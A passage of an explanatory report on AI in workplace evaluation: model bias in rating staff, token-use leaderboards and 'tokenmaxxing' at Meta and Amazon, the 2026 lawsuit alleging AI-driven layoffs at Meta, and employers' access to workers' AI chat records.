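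Bias based on disability or dialect is harder to test for, because employers often have no record of either, but both can affect a rating in obvious ways. Talent Signal assesses how clearly support agents communicate, which could count against someone with dyslexia or a non-standard dialect. Managers can also introduce bias themselves. In the *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* survey, a third of the managers who used AI for layoffs had it factor in workers' sick days or medical leave. The lawyer Peter Cassat told HR Dive that buying the tool from another company doesn't protect an employer from liability for discrimination.

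### Compared with human raters

Without a model, the evaluator is usually a manager, whose judgment is also flawed. Dellarocas notes that different managers often describe identical performance very differently, depending on their memory, their storytelling and how well they know the employee. Managers also have a reason to be lenient, because they have to keep working with the people they rate. Josh Bersin argues that Talent Signal is less biased than managers, who tend to favour the people physically close to them.

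Models have some advantages over managers. They can read far more of an employee's work than a manager has time for, and office friendships don't influence them. Rippling hopes this will help people whose managers are too quiet to argue for them. Models are also much easier to test. An employer can change one paragraph in 566 CVs and see how the model's choices change, but no manager would read them all or judge each one as if it were new.

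Models can be lenient raters. Mao and colleagues had to compare CVs in pairs because models often gave uniformly high scores when they rated them one at a time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models also often confuse separate criteria, such as a text's fluency and its relevance. An employee who writes well may therefore get credit for judgement too.

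Developers often defend a model by showing that it agrees with human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this proves little if the human ratings were inconsistent or invalid. They are writing about ratings of text, but the same problem applies to ratings of workers, since a model that perfectly reproduced managers' past reviews would also reproduce their favouritism.

A model's consistency can make its mistakes worse. A cautious employee whose manager dislikes cautious people can move to another team. But if the whole company uses a model that rates cautious people lower, changing teams won't help, and if other companies use it too, changing jobs may not help either.

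### What workers have reason to do

Workers who know about these preferences can exploit them. The CV experiment suggests that they would benefit from mentioning AI even where it is barely relevant and leaving out its mistakes. Effusive praise for AI would add little with most of the models. This discourages a useful habit, because an employee who says "I always check the figures it gives me" takes a risk that a less careful colleague avoids.

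Workers also have a reason to write with AI, ideally the same model that will read the result. Using the same model is easy when the employer supplies it. Citi let staff draft self-evaluations with its AI tools a few months before it gave managers Performance Assist. If nine members of a ten-person team do this, none of the nine gains an advantage over the other eight, but the tenth may look worse than all of them even if their work is no better. This pressure could lead everyone to use the tool even if they would all prefer not to.

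Employers lose information as a result, because self-assessments were one of the few places where employees explained their thinking in their own words. Managers in Singapore already find it hard to tell whose thinking is behind the work they rate, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), which cites a survey commissioned by the software company monday.com.

### When every review is machine-drafted

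Many employers ask for a self-review, reviews from colleagues and a review from the manager, because each person sees different things. If everyone uses the same chatbot to search the same files, the reviews may all repeat the same mistake. Suppose an employee's self-review exaggerates their part in a project. A colleague's chatbot finds the claim in a shared document and includes it in the peer review. The manager's tool then reads both reviews and reports that colleagues confirm the employee's leading role, even though the employee is the only source of the claim.

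The statistics of averages show how much this matters. If each of n reviews has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If three reviews are each typically off by one point and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 0.58 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 0.93 points, so the second and third reviews add little. These figures are illustrative, and the real correlation would depend on how much people edited their drafts.

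The loss may be small where the reviews weren't very useful before. Fewer than a quarter of Meta's managers found peer feedback helpful, according to Mediaweek's *Meta revamps reviews with bigger bonuses for top staff*. Employers who value peer feedback could ask colleagues to describe, without a chatbot, one or two things they saw the employee do. The answers would be shorter and rougher, but less likely to share the same mistakes.

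## Rankings of employees by AI use at Meta and Amazon

Some employers that let staff write reviews with AI also judge them on how much they use it. Duolingo, the language-learning app company, said in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) recalls that the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". Meta's head of personnel announced that in 2026 the company would treat "AI-driven impact" as one of the main things it expects of employees, as *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) notes, citing Business Insider.

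Employers have difficulty measuring an employee's impact, but they can easily count the tokens the employee uses. A token is a unit of text, about four characters long, that developers use to measure and bill for the use of a language model. By early 2026, employees at several technology companies were "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as they could.

### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

On 6 April 2026, The Information reported that a Meta employee had used company data to rank colleagues by how many tokens they used. The ranking was called "Claudeonomics", after Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It covered more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 heaviest users. According to Gizmodo, employees could earn the titles "Token Legend", "Model Connoisseur", "Cache Wizard" and "Session Immortal".

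Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 708 million each. The top user accounted for 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

A high count doesn't prove waste, since one engineer can run many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on useful work. But *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, says some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers. A few Meta engineers told Gergely, for the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, and that this was clear from their stored prompts. One also linked some of the company's outages to what looked like careless AI-written code.

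The ranking disappeared two days after the first report. According to a notice in its place, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. Neither explanation mentioned gaming of the ranking. Munis writes that Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers.

By June, Meta was worried about the cost of employees' AI use. The Information (2026) reported that the company had told staff it would limit their token use, weeks after pushing them to adopt AI tools. Meta's memo to staff projected that internal use alone would cost billions of dollars in 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *员工骂高管、限token使用量、扎克伯格承认犯错* (2026). Meta planned to track spending centrally, set budgets and send alerts about unusual jumps, so employees who had spent the spring raising their token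 counts might now need to explain them.

### Amazon's KiroRank

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, Amazon wanted over 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, and in early 2026 it started to record token use on internal leaderboards. The company told employees that the figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one said. Employees told the newspaper that some colleagues used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, to run unnecessary tasks.

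A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked employees by their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Users could also earn badges that appeared beside their names in the staff directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026).

Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking. One cheated after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. Workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and the same employee called maximising the output "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). If this account is right, AI use affected at least one review, although Amazon had said that token figures would not affect reviews.

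Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The internal announcement said that the ranking had achieved its goal of making staff aware of what AI could do, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told employees that it closed because people had padded their token use and driven up costs. Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told reporters that KiroRank was a test version and never an approved tool.

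Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to what the company wants, although someone still has to decide which code is useful.

### Amazon's later guidance

In October 2026, Amazon's engineering leaders told staff that they should ideally measure, and be measured by, long-term outcomes. Their memo, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". The leaders say Amazon used them because outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. They say an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should document why and tell their manager, and that they consider this a useful finding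 rather than a failure by the engineer.

However, the memo also says that the metrics correlate well with results and that engineers can use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. Tilo (2026) points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo doesn't say whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

A correlation between token use and results is weak support for judging individuals by their tokens. The most productive engineers may use every tool more, and some teams have work that suits AI better. The correlation could also fade once employees know that managers are watching, in line with Goodhart's law. Terkowitz acknowledges that using the metrics as targets could be harmful, but trusts Amazon's engineers to avoid the harm. The experience with KiroRank gives some reason to doubt that they will.

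The memo advises managers to look at employees near the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to find out why they use it so little, and at those near the 90th, to check that their delivery has risen along with their use. These checks make it riskier to pad AI use to an extreme, but they also give an engineer who wants to avoid questions a reason to stay near the middle, whatever the work requires.

### Why tokens are so easy to inflate

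An engineer who wants to use more tokens only has to give an agent another instruction, and the agent can keep working while the engineer sleeps. The top Meta user's 281 billion tokens over 30 days average about 108,000 a second, more than any person could type or read. Warehouse pickers and telephone fundraisers have less control over their results, because a picker's rate depends on the route and the conveyor, and a fundraiser needs someone else to pledge money.

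The employer also pays for the tokens, so an engineer who pads a token count loses no money, unlike a salesperson who secretly buys the company's products to meet a target. A simple audit wouldn't catch the padding, because the tokens were actually used. Someone would have to read the prompts and judge whether the work had a purpose.

In the support-desk example, the bonus for closing tickets did harm by drawing attention away from helping colleagues. An agent left running in the background takes almost no attention, so the main loss is money. But tokenmaxxing can also slow people down. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking an AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, even though the AI took ten times as long. The engineer also had it prototype features that nobody intended to build and do tasks that would have been faster to do by hand. The engineer, who was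 fairly new, didn't want to top the ranking but was afraid of appearing to use too little AI.

At Salesforce, a business software company, employees were under pressure to meet a minimum spend on AI tools. An engineer there told Gergely that a small program on employees' computers showed their spending next to the amount the company expected, updated every 15 minutes. The minimum was $100 for the coding tool Claude Code and $70 for its rival Cursor. Employees could also look up any colleague's spending, and many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it.

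That strategy can't work for everyone. If all employees aim for 10% above last month's average, the average rises by 10% a month and more than triples in a year, even if nobody has more useful work for AI to do.

Unlike the Houston teachers, the Salesforce employees could see, understand and check their score. This made the score easier to contest but also easier to game. If the count is accurate, a worker has no error to appeal. The better complaint is that the count measures the wrong thing, which a correction procedure wouldn't fix.

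### What an inflated account costs

Suppose an employee has an agent reread 100,000 tokens of old code once a minute for eight hours every night. The agent makes 480 passes and processes 48 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the lowest price that Munis gives for the model Claude Opus 4.6, this costs

48 × $5 = $240 a night

Over 20 nights, the employee would use 960 million tokens and spend $4,800, well above Meta's 30-day average, without doing any work. The actual bill could be far lower, because developers often charge much less for text that a model has recently processed.

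At the same price of $5 per million tokens, the top Meta user's 281 billion tokens over 30 days would cost about $1.4 million. Other assumptions about price give very different results. Gergely estimates that Meta's total would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's published prices, or an average of about $15 per million tokens. He also guesses that Meta gets a discount but could still have paid $100 million or more, which would be at least $1.66 per million tokens.

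| Price per million tokens | All Meta staff, 30 days | Top user, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.66 | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| $5 | $301 million | $1.4 million |
| $15 | $900 million | $4.2 million |

Nobody has published evidence that the top user's work was padding, and only part of the company's total was waste. But if a tenth of the tokens did nothing useful, they would have cost $10 million in one month at the lowest price in the table.

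AI developers gain from this, since they sell the tokens. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that Meta gained too, because records of employees using AI could help train its own coding model. This is speculation, and it does not fit well with Meta's account that one employee built the ranking independently. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reports that Meta and Microsoft have since tried to reduce employees' use of Claude.

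### The case for counting AI use

People who defend these measures argue that workers need a push to learn new tools, because learning takes time up front and the benefit comes later. If an engineer spends 20 hours learning a tool that then saves an hour a week, they are still seven hours behind after 13 weeks of using it, but 32 hours ahead after a year. An engineer whose manager judges them every quarter may sensibly put off learning the tool, even though the employer would benefit if they learned it.

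Shopify is the best example of a ranking that may have helped. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when AI coding tools were weaker and many developers were still experimenting. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company celebrated heavy users who did great work with AI and asked them what they were building. Gergely thinks these conversations would have exposed most tokenmaxxing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off an account when daily spending jumps, until the user confirms the jump was deliberate. Most of the evidence that the approach worked comes from Shopify, and its chief executive has since complained about "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to sort out.

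The argument for pushing employees to use AI justifies getting them to try a tool, but not rewarding them for each additional billion tokens. Amazon's weekly target fits this argument better than a ranking does, because an engineer can meet the target with one pointless prompt that costs almost nothing. A ranking has no upper limit, so someone can always gain by using more.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, favours heavy use for a different reason. He said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of their salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". If that is true, the engineer costs twice as much and produces 2.5 to 5 times as much per dollar. But Bosworth was describing one exceptional engineer, who may have used many tokens because they had many good ideas. Other engineers might not become as productive if a ranking made them spend as much. Nvidia's head,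 Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that run many AI models, so it profits when other companies adopt this view.

Duolingo has since reversed its policy of rating employees on AI use. An employer that rates the work itself already rewards AI use wherever it helps, so a separate score for AI use is useful only while employees are still learning to use AI, or where the employer can't judge their work.

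### A penalty for using AI

Colleagues may judge an employee's AI use quite differently from how a dashboard scores it. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In the first, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it.

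In another experiment, participants read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They did rate the employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others.

The penalty for using AI depended on who was judging and on the task. In a simulated hiring task, participants who didn't use AI were less likely to pick a candidate who used it regularly, while frequent users tended to prefer such a candidate. The penalty could disappear when AI was clearly useful for the task. It may therefore be weak among engineers at Meta or Amazon, where most people use AI, and stronger in offices where few do. The participants were also judging strangers from short descriptions, whereas a manager who has seen years of someone's work has better evidence of whether they are lazy.

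A worker can therefore face one evaluator that rewards AI use and another that penalises it. The language models that Mao and colleagues tested marked down candidates who were sceptical of AI, so an applicant who praises AI to get past a model may put off a human interviewer who doesn't use AI. Inside a company, an engineer might leave an agent running overnight to raise their usage figures on the dashboard, yet keep quiet about the AI help that improved a report. The employer would then have a record of the useless tokens, and colleagues wouldn't learn about a technique worth copying.

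## The lawsuit over Meta's 2026 layoffs

Twenty-six current and former Meta employees sued the company in federal court in the Northern District of California on 13 July 2026. They allege that Meta used data from internal AI systems, including token counts, to choose whom to lay off, and that this penalised people who had taken medical or family leave. Meta says people made the choices. No court has decided which account is true, and the question will probably go to private arbitrators.

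### The layoffs and the people who sued

On 23 April 2026, Meta told staff that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, on 20 May. It wanted to become more efficient and offset its heavy spending on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Those selected lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May but stayed on the payroll, and the first of them were due to leave on 22 July, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

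The anonymous plaintiffs include engineers, managers, researchers and designers. In the two years before the layoffs, each had taken or sought legally protected leave, or sought an adjustment for a disability, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, a law firm's summary of the case. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) counts eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who took parental leave. One plaintiff, a scientist, learned two days before she gave birth that she was losing her job, according to HR Grapevine's *'Penalized'* (2026). Another says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for layoff. If that is true, he may have a case even if Meta did not use AI.

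### What each system allegedly did

The complaint names several systems. Finet's *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias* and eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Layoff Decisions for AI, by AI, and Because of AI* (2026) describe them. Meta disputes that any of these systems selected anyone for layoff.

| System | What it allegedly contributed |
|---|---|
| Metamate, Meta's in-house assistant | Helped to score, rank and select employees |
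| "Second-brain" agents, which employees trained on their own messages and documents | Supplied data about employees' work |
| Activity monitoring | Turned keystrokes, mouse movements, screen content, browsing and messages into a productivity score |
| Token dashboards | Counted AI use and sorted staff into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI First" |
| AI-assisted reviews and rankings, including a program called Checkpoint | Rated performance, with AI adoption as Checkpoint's main measure |

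The plaintiffs allege that people on leave could not produce the data these systems counted, and that the systems recorded the gap as "reduced performance". They don't allege that Meta fed anyone's diagnosis into the software. According to the complaint, Meta neither adjusted the figures nor individually reviewed people who had taken leave.

The complaint gives no formula, weights or full analysis of who was selected, as the Miami Herald's *Former employees accuse Meta of using AI to target workers on leave* points out. It describes data that Meta allegedly had, but not how those data led to any particular employee's selection. The allegation about Metamate is especially vague because it leaves open whether the assistant ranked employees directly or only helped write reviews that managers later consulted.

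The allegation about activity monitoring has a timing problem. Reuters first reported in April 2026 that Meta was recording keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, according to Engadget's *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems*. Unless the recording started well before that, Meta had only a few weeks of data when it made the cuts. Meta later paused the programme because employees could see recorded private chats.

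### What Meta says

Meta's main evidence is a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a director in its personnel department. According to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, Doan said that business leaders chose people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. Doan said that AI made none of the decisions and that no plaintiff was selected because of leave or disability. Meta has also denied using employees' AI use as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews, as Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is…*

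Both sides could be partly right, because a manager could choose every name personally and still rely on a performance rating that an AI system had influenced. Most of Doan's criteria, such as location, don't depend on how much someone worked in a given period, but performance ratings may. A manager's approval doesn't make a ranking fair. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, advice to employers from the law firm Holland & Hart, recommends that reviewers check whether the ranking accounted for time on leave.

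The denial about performance reviews is harder to reconcile with the complaint, which alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that reviews would consider how much they used AI. Meta had also made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation for 2026. Meta could reply that it judges what people achieve with AI, not how much they use it, but reviewers would still have to allow for leave, because someone away for three months will achieve less with AI too.

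### How leave lowers a score

Suppose two engineers each use one million tokens in every week they work. Over 26 weeks, one works throughout and the other takes 13 weeks of leave.

| | Weeks worked | Total tokens | Tokens per week worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leave | 26 | 26 million | 1 million |
| 13 weeks of leave | 13 | 13 million | 1 million |

Now suppose they have eight teammates who take no leave and each use between 600,000 and 900,000 tokens a week, for totals of 15.6 million to 23.4 million. The engineer who took leave is joint first of ten by weekly use but last by total use, so a manager who had to cut the person with the lowest total would cut that engineer.

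The effect can outlast the leave. If a dashboard shows the latest 26 weeks, the engineer's total stays at 13 million for the first 13 weeks back at work, because each new week replaces an earlier week of work. It returns to 26 million only after 26 weeks back. This would fit the plaintiffs' claim that employees' Checkpoint scores fell sharply after they returned from leave, but it doesn't prove that Checkpoint worked this way.

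Dividing by the weeks worked fixes the simple case, but people often do less just before and after leave because they hand over projects before they go and catch up when they return. If the engineer works at half the usual rate for two weeks on either side of the leave, the total falls to 11 million and the average to about 846,000 a week. A teammate who uses 900,000 a week now ranks higher. Meta could leave out those four weeks too, but somebody would have to decide which weeks were slow because of the leave, and the score would then rest on only nine weeks.

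An employee with a disability may have no weeks of absence to leave out of the average. An engineer who works all 26 weeks but uses 700,000 tokens a week because of a disability would still have a low average. The employer would have to ask whether the number of tokens matters to the job at all, since a colleague could use 13 million in an afternoon by leaving an agent to reread old code.

Meta would gain little from this kind of error, since it could lose a better engineer than the one it kept. The teammate who would otherwise have ranked last would benefit most.

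### The legal theories

The Family and Medical Leave Act lets eligible US employees take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a birth or a serious illness. Employers cannot treat that leave as a "negative factor" in employment decisions, including layoffs. This rule probably gives the plaintiffs their most direct claim, because they don't have to show that Meta treated one group worse than another. If leave lowered an employee's score and Meta selected them for layoff because of that score, it may not matter that the software had no record of why they were away.

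The disability claims rely mainly on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination and requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires adjustments for pregnancy. Employers can generally hold disabled employees to the same production standards as everyone else. Meta would have trouble using that argument to defend a token count, because tokens are something it buys rather than work its engineers produce. The argument would be stronger for a measure of finished work.

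The plaintiffs also allege disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They argue that a process that counts absence as poor performance hurts women more than men, because women take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving. An employer can defend such a process by showing that the job requires it. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but Ortutay and Olson note that workers can still sue on their own.

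A disparate impact claim needs figures for the whole layoff. If a company with 30,000 women and 50,000 men laid off 3,900 women and 4,100 men, it would cut 13% of the women and 8.2% of the men, making women almost 60% more likely to lose their jobs. An auditor who instead compared the shares who kept their jobs would divide 87% by 91.8% and get an impact ratio of 0.95, well above 0.8, the level below which a ratio is usually treated as a warning sign. A statistical test would still detect the disparity, because chance could not plausibly explain it with numbers this large.

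The 26 plaintiffs' histories can't provide these figures, because the lawsuit is about leave and adjustments and all of the plaintiffs took or sought them. If 4,000 of a company's 80,000 employees had recently taken leave, a 10% layoff that ignored leave would still include about 400 of them on average.

Some claims depend on Meta having used an automated system. California's rules on automated employment decisions prohibit systems that have a discriminatory effect based on sex or disability. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta failed to test its systems for bias as California and New York City laws require, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. If people chose whom to lay off without such a system, these claims would fail, but the claim that managers penalized someone for taking leave could survive.

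### Why the judge let the layoffs go ahead

Meta's employees agree, as a condition of their jobs, to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and each must bring a separate claim. The agreement still lets them ask a court for temporary orders, so the plaintiffs, who had already started arbitration, asked Judge William Orrick to preserve their jobs until an independent audit was complete and arbitrators had decided their claims.

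On 17 July, Orrick refused to issue an emergency order. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits but had not shown that they were likely to win. The two sides' sworn statements conflicted sharply, and the plaintiffs had no direct evidence of how Meta had made its choices because, he wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He felt bound to accept Meta's account for the time being. He wrote that the arbitrations would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence (Black 2026, *'Wave of the Future'*).

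The plaintiffs' lawyers said the order confirmed that the core of the case was moving forward. That reading is optimistic, since "serious questions" is a lower standard than a likelihood of success, and meeting it does not establish that Meta used AI to select anyone.

Orrick's other reason was that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award could not put right. They listed five losses: health insurance, leave time, unvested shares, immigration status and the chance to undo the layoffs once they were final. Their lawyer, Barbara Cowan, argued that nobody gets a second chance to bond with a new baby. Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, replied that the plaintiffs were losing only the employer's subsidy for their insurance and could recover such losses later. Orrick agreed with Meta on everything except immigration.

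Four plaintiffs had work visas sponsored by Meta and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected those four. The order did not require an explanation for the other 22 plaintiffs.

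The plaintiffs also wanted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order to protect their jobs during the arbitrations. Meta opposed it on 10 August, arguing that it would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that arbitrators could grant everything the plaintiffs wanted, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, the latest reported step in the case, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably succeed. Orrick suggested they ask the arbitrators for the audit.

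Companies say arbitration is quicker and cheaper than going to court. But it is also confidential. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that a worker who proved a system was discriminatory would have no way to tell the others making the same claim. Twenty-six people may therefore each have to prove how Meta's systems worked, and they may get different results.

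Uber faced a tougher test in Amsterdam than Meta did in California, because the Amsterdam court expected Uber to show that its human reviews were real. Meta's statement that people had made the decisions was enough to defeat the emergency request, because the plaintiffs could not disprove it. The comparison isn't exact, since the Amsterdam court was ruling on access to information, while Orrick was deciding whether to stop a layoff before either side had tested the evidence.

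### When a worker trains the evidence

HR Grapevine reports that Meta required staff to train their second-brain agents on their own communications and documents. To make such an agent useful, an employee may also have to give it rough notes and unfinished drafts, or explain which parts of a job they find difficult. The employee therefore supplies much of the agent's information. A warehouse scanner, by contrast, records what workers do, and they know it belongs to their employer.

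An employer could use the agent against the employee by counting how often they used it or asking it to summarise what they had done that year. If the agent could reproduce much of the employee's work, the employer might also decide that it no longer needed the employee. The plaintiffs' narrower argument about leave concerns data that were missing because people were away, and it doesn't require anyone at Meta to have searched the agents for damaging admissions.

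If the allegation is true, employees who share very little with the agent may look slow to adopt AI, but those who share everything may be creating a record that the company could use in the next round of layoffs. A sensible employee might share finished, flattering work and keep doubts and failed attempts elsewhere. That would make the agent less useful to the employee and its account of their work less accurate.

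Leave is also harder to correct for in a written summary than in a token count, which can be divided by the number of weeks worked. Suppose a manager asks an agent what an employee contributed between January and June, and it replies that they made "limited contributions in the spring". If the employee was on leave from March to May, the statement is true but misleading. Someone has to notice the leave and either rewrite the summary or give the model the leave dates and have it try again.

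The same material could help an employee by showing work that a manager had forgotten. But the plaintiffs lost access to Meta's systems, and presumably to their agents, on the day they learned of the layoffs. Their lawyers said that Meta "holds virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former employees to come forward.

### What records would settle it

The plaintiffs need to trace a name on the final list back to the information used to select it. The most useful records would be dated drafts of the list, the instructions managers received and any spreadsheets they used. Logs could show whether managers opened the token dashboards or asked Metamate to compare employees. The plaintiffs would also need the data behind their performance ratings to check how leave affected the ratings.

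Meta needs many of the same records. Doan can hardly have witnessed all of the roughly 8,000 selections, so the statement's reliability depends on the information Doan relied on. Meta's case would be much stronger if it could produce criteria it wrote before choosing any names and the reasons each manager recorded at the time. Logs showing that nobody who chose names had opened the dashboards would support Meta's denial. A log showing that a manager did open one would be less conclusive, because the manager may have ignored the dashboard's contents.

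The audit the plaintiffs want would examine the inputs and their weights, recalculate the scores without the effects of leave or disability adjustments, and identify any plaintiff whose selection the new scores didn't support. In the ten-person team, the engineer who took leave would move from last to joint first, and a selection based on total tokens would be indefensible. But an engineer who had used only 500,000 tokens a week before taking the same leave would come last by either measure. The audit might therefore help only some plaintiffs, even if it found that Meta had used a flawed ranking.

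An auditor can recalculate a token count years later, but a language model may answer the same question differently the next day, and Meta may have replaced the model by the time an arbitrator asks. To check an answer Metamate gave a manager, the auditor would need the original question, the answer, the documents it used and the model version. The plaintiffs asked the court to order Meta to preserve all data, models and documents related to the layoffs. Meta could argue that California's four-year retention rule for automated decisions doesn't apply because people made the decisions.

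## Work assistants whose conversations the employer can read

The employees suing Meta allege that it used data from AI agents they had trained on their own messages, which Meta disputes. Employers can get similar material without a custom-built agent. The business versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all let an employer measure how much individual workers use the assistant, and give someone at the company a way to read what a worker typed.

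### What the employer can see

Usage counts are the easiest data for employers to get. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a spreadsheet with each worker's name, email address, number of messages and rank within the company, but no message text. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes analytics that show the members with the most chats, a leaderboard for Claude Code and, on some plans, each person's token use and spending.

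Google rates each worker's use of Gemini over the past 28 days as high, medium, low or zero. According to Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization*, "low" means four uses or fewer, and "high" means the top tenth of users, provided they used it at least 20 times. Microsoft counts prompts and active days for each person with a Copilot licence. By default, it hides the names of people who use Copilot Chat without a licence.

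Getting the conversations themselves takes an extra step, which depends on the product.

| Product | How the employer gets conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance logs, if a workspace owner grants permission to read messages |
| ChatGPT Business | An owner's export of a member's data, where that option is available |
| Claude Enterprise | A compliance connection that retrieves chats, files and session transcripts |
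| Claude Team | A data export that the account's "Primary Owner" requests |
| Gemini app | A search by user and date in Google Vault, an archive for legal and compliance work |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A search of the worker's mailbox, where Microsoft stores prompts and responses |

Workers have little control over these records. OpenAI's logs include chats that a worker has locked with a PIN (*Compliance API documentation*). OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days, but an employer can download them and keep them longer. Google Vault lets administrators search and export Gemini conversations (Google, 2025). Retention rules added later can keep a chat readable to administrators after a worker deletes it (Google, 2026). These rules don't cover Gemini's writing help inside Gmail and Docs.

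Microsoft stores Copilot prompts in a hidden folder in the worker's own mailbox (davidrobbins, 2026, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, Microsoft's security blog). It also offers tools that scan prompts for leaks, harassment or "unethical behavior". Some of these tools replace usernames with pseudonyms, and at least one shows the text only to staff with a special role.

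The record can extend beyond the chat window. Anthropic's Compliance API covers sessions in Claude's add-ins for Microsoft and Google documents, in its browser extension and in Claude Code, including sessions on the worker's own machine if the worker signs in with the company account. A company can also have its security server inspect each prompt before Claude receives it and block some of them.

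Until May 2026, OpenAI's privacy terms said that "only end users can view their conversations" within an organisation, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The terms now say that administrators can view, export and delete those conversations. OpenAI had already replaced an older system for logging conversations with its current one in March, so the new wording probably describes access that some employers already had. If so, a worker who relied on the old wording would have misjudged who could read their chats.

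OpenAI's guidance for smaller companies is still confusing. *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that others don't automatically see a member's chats and that usage analytics don't give access to them. But *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, which also applies to Business accounts, says an administrator may be able to access prompts, files and conversation history. The two pages are compatible, because chats that nobody sees automatically may still be available on request. The second page also says that if a worker opens an account independently and the employer later takes over its management, for example by claiming the company's email domain, the employer may gain access to that account's data.

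These documents describe what employers can do, but few employers may ever do it. Access to the chats is mainly for legal cases, security and misconduct investigations, and an employer facing a lawsuit may have to preserve them. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, wrote in September that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. OpenAI advises employers not to use its compliance records to judge individual performance, according to Worklytics' *How to Export and Analyze ChatGPT Enterprise Usage Data*, but workers can't tell whether their employer follows that advice. Worklytics sells software that uses those records to count prompts and identify "laggards", although it says that it stores no message content and shows results only for groups above a minimum size.

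### Whether workers are told

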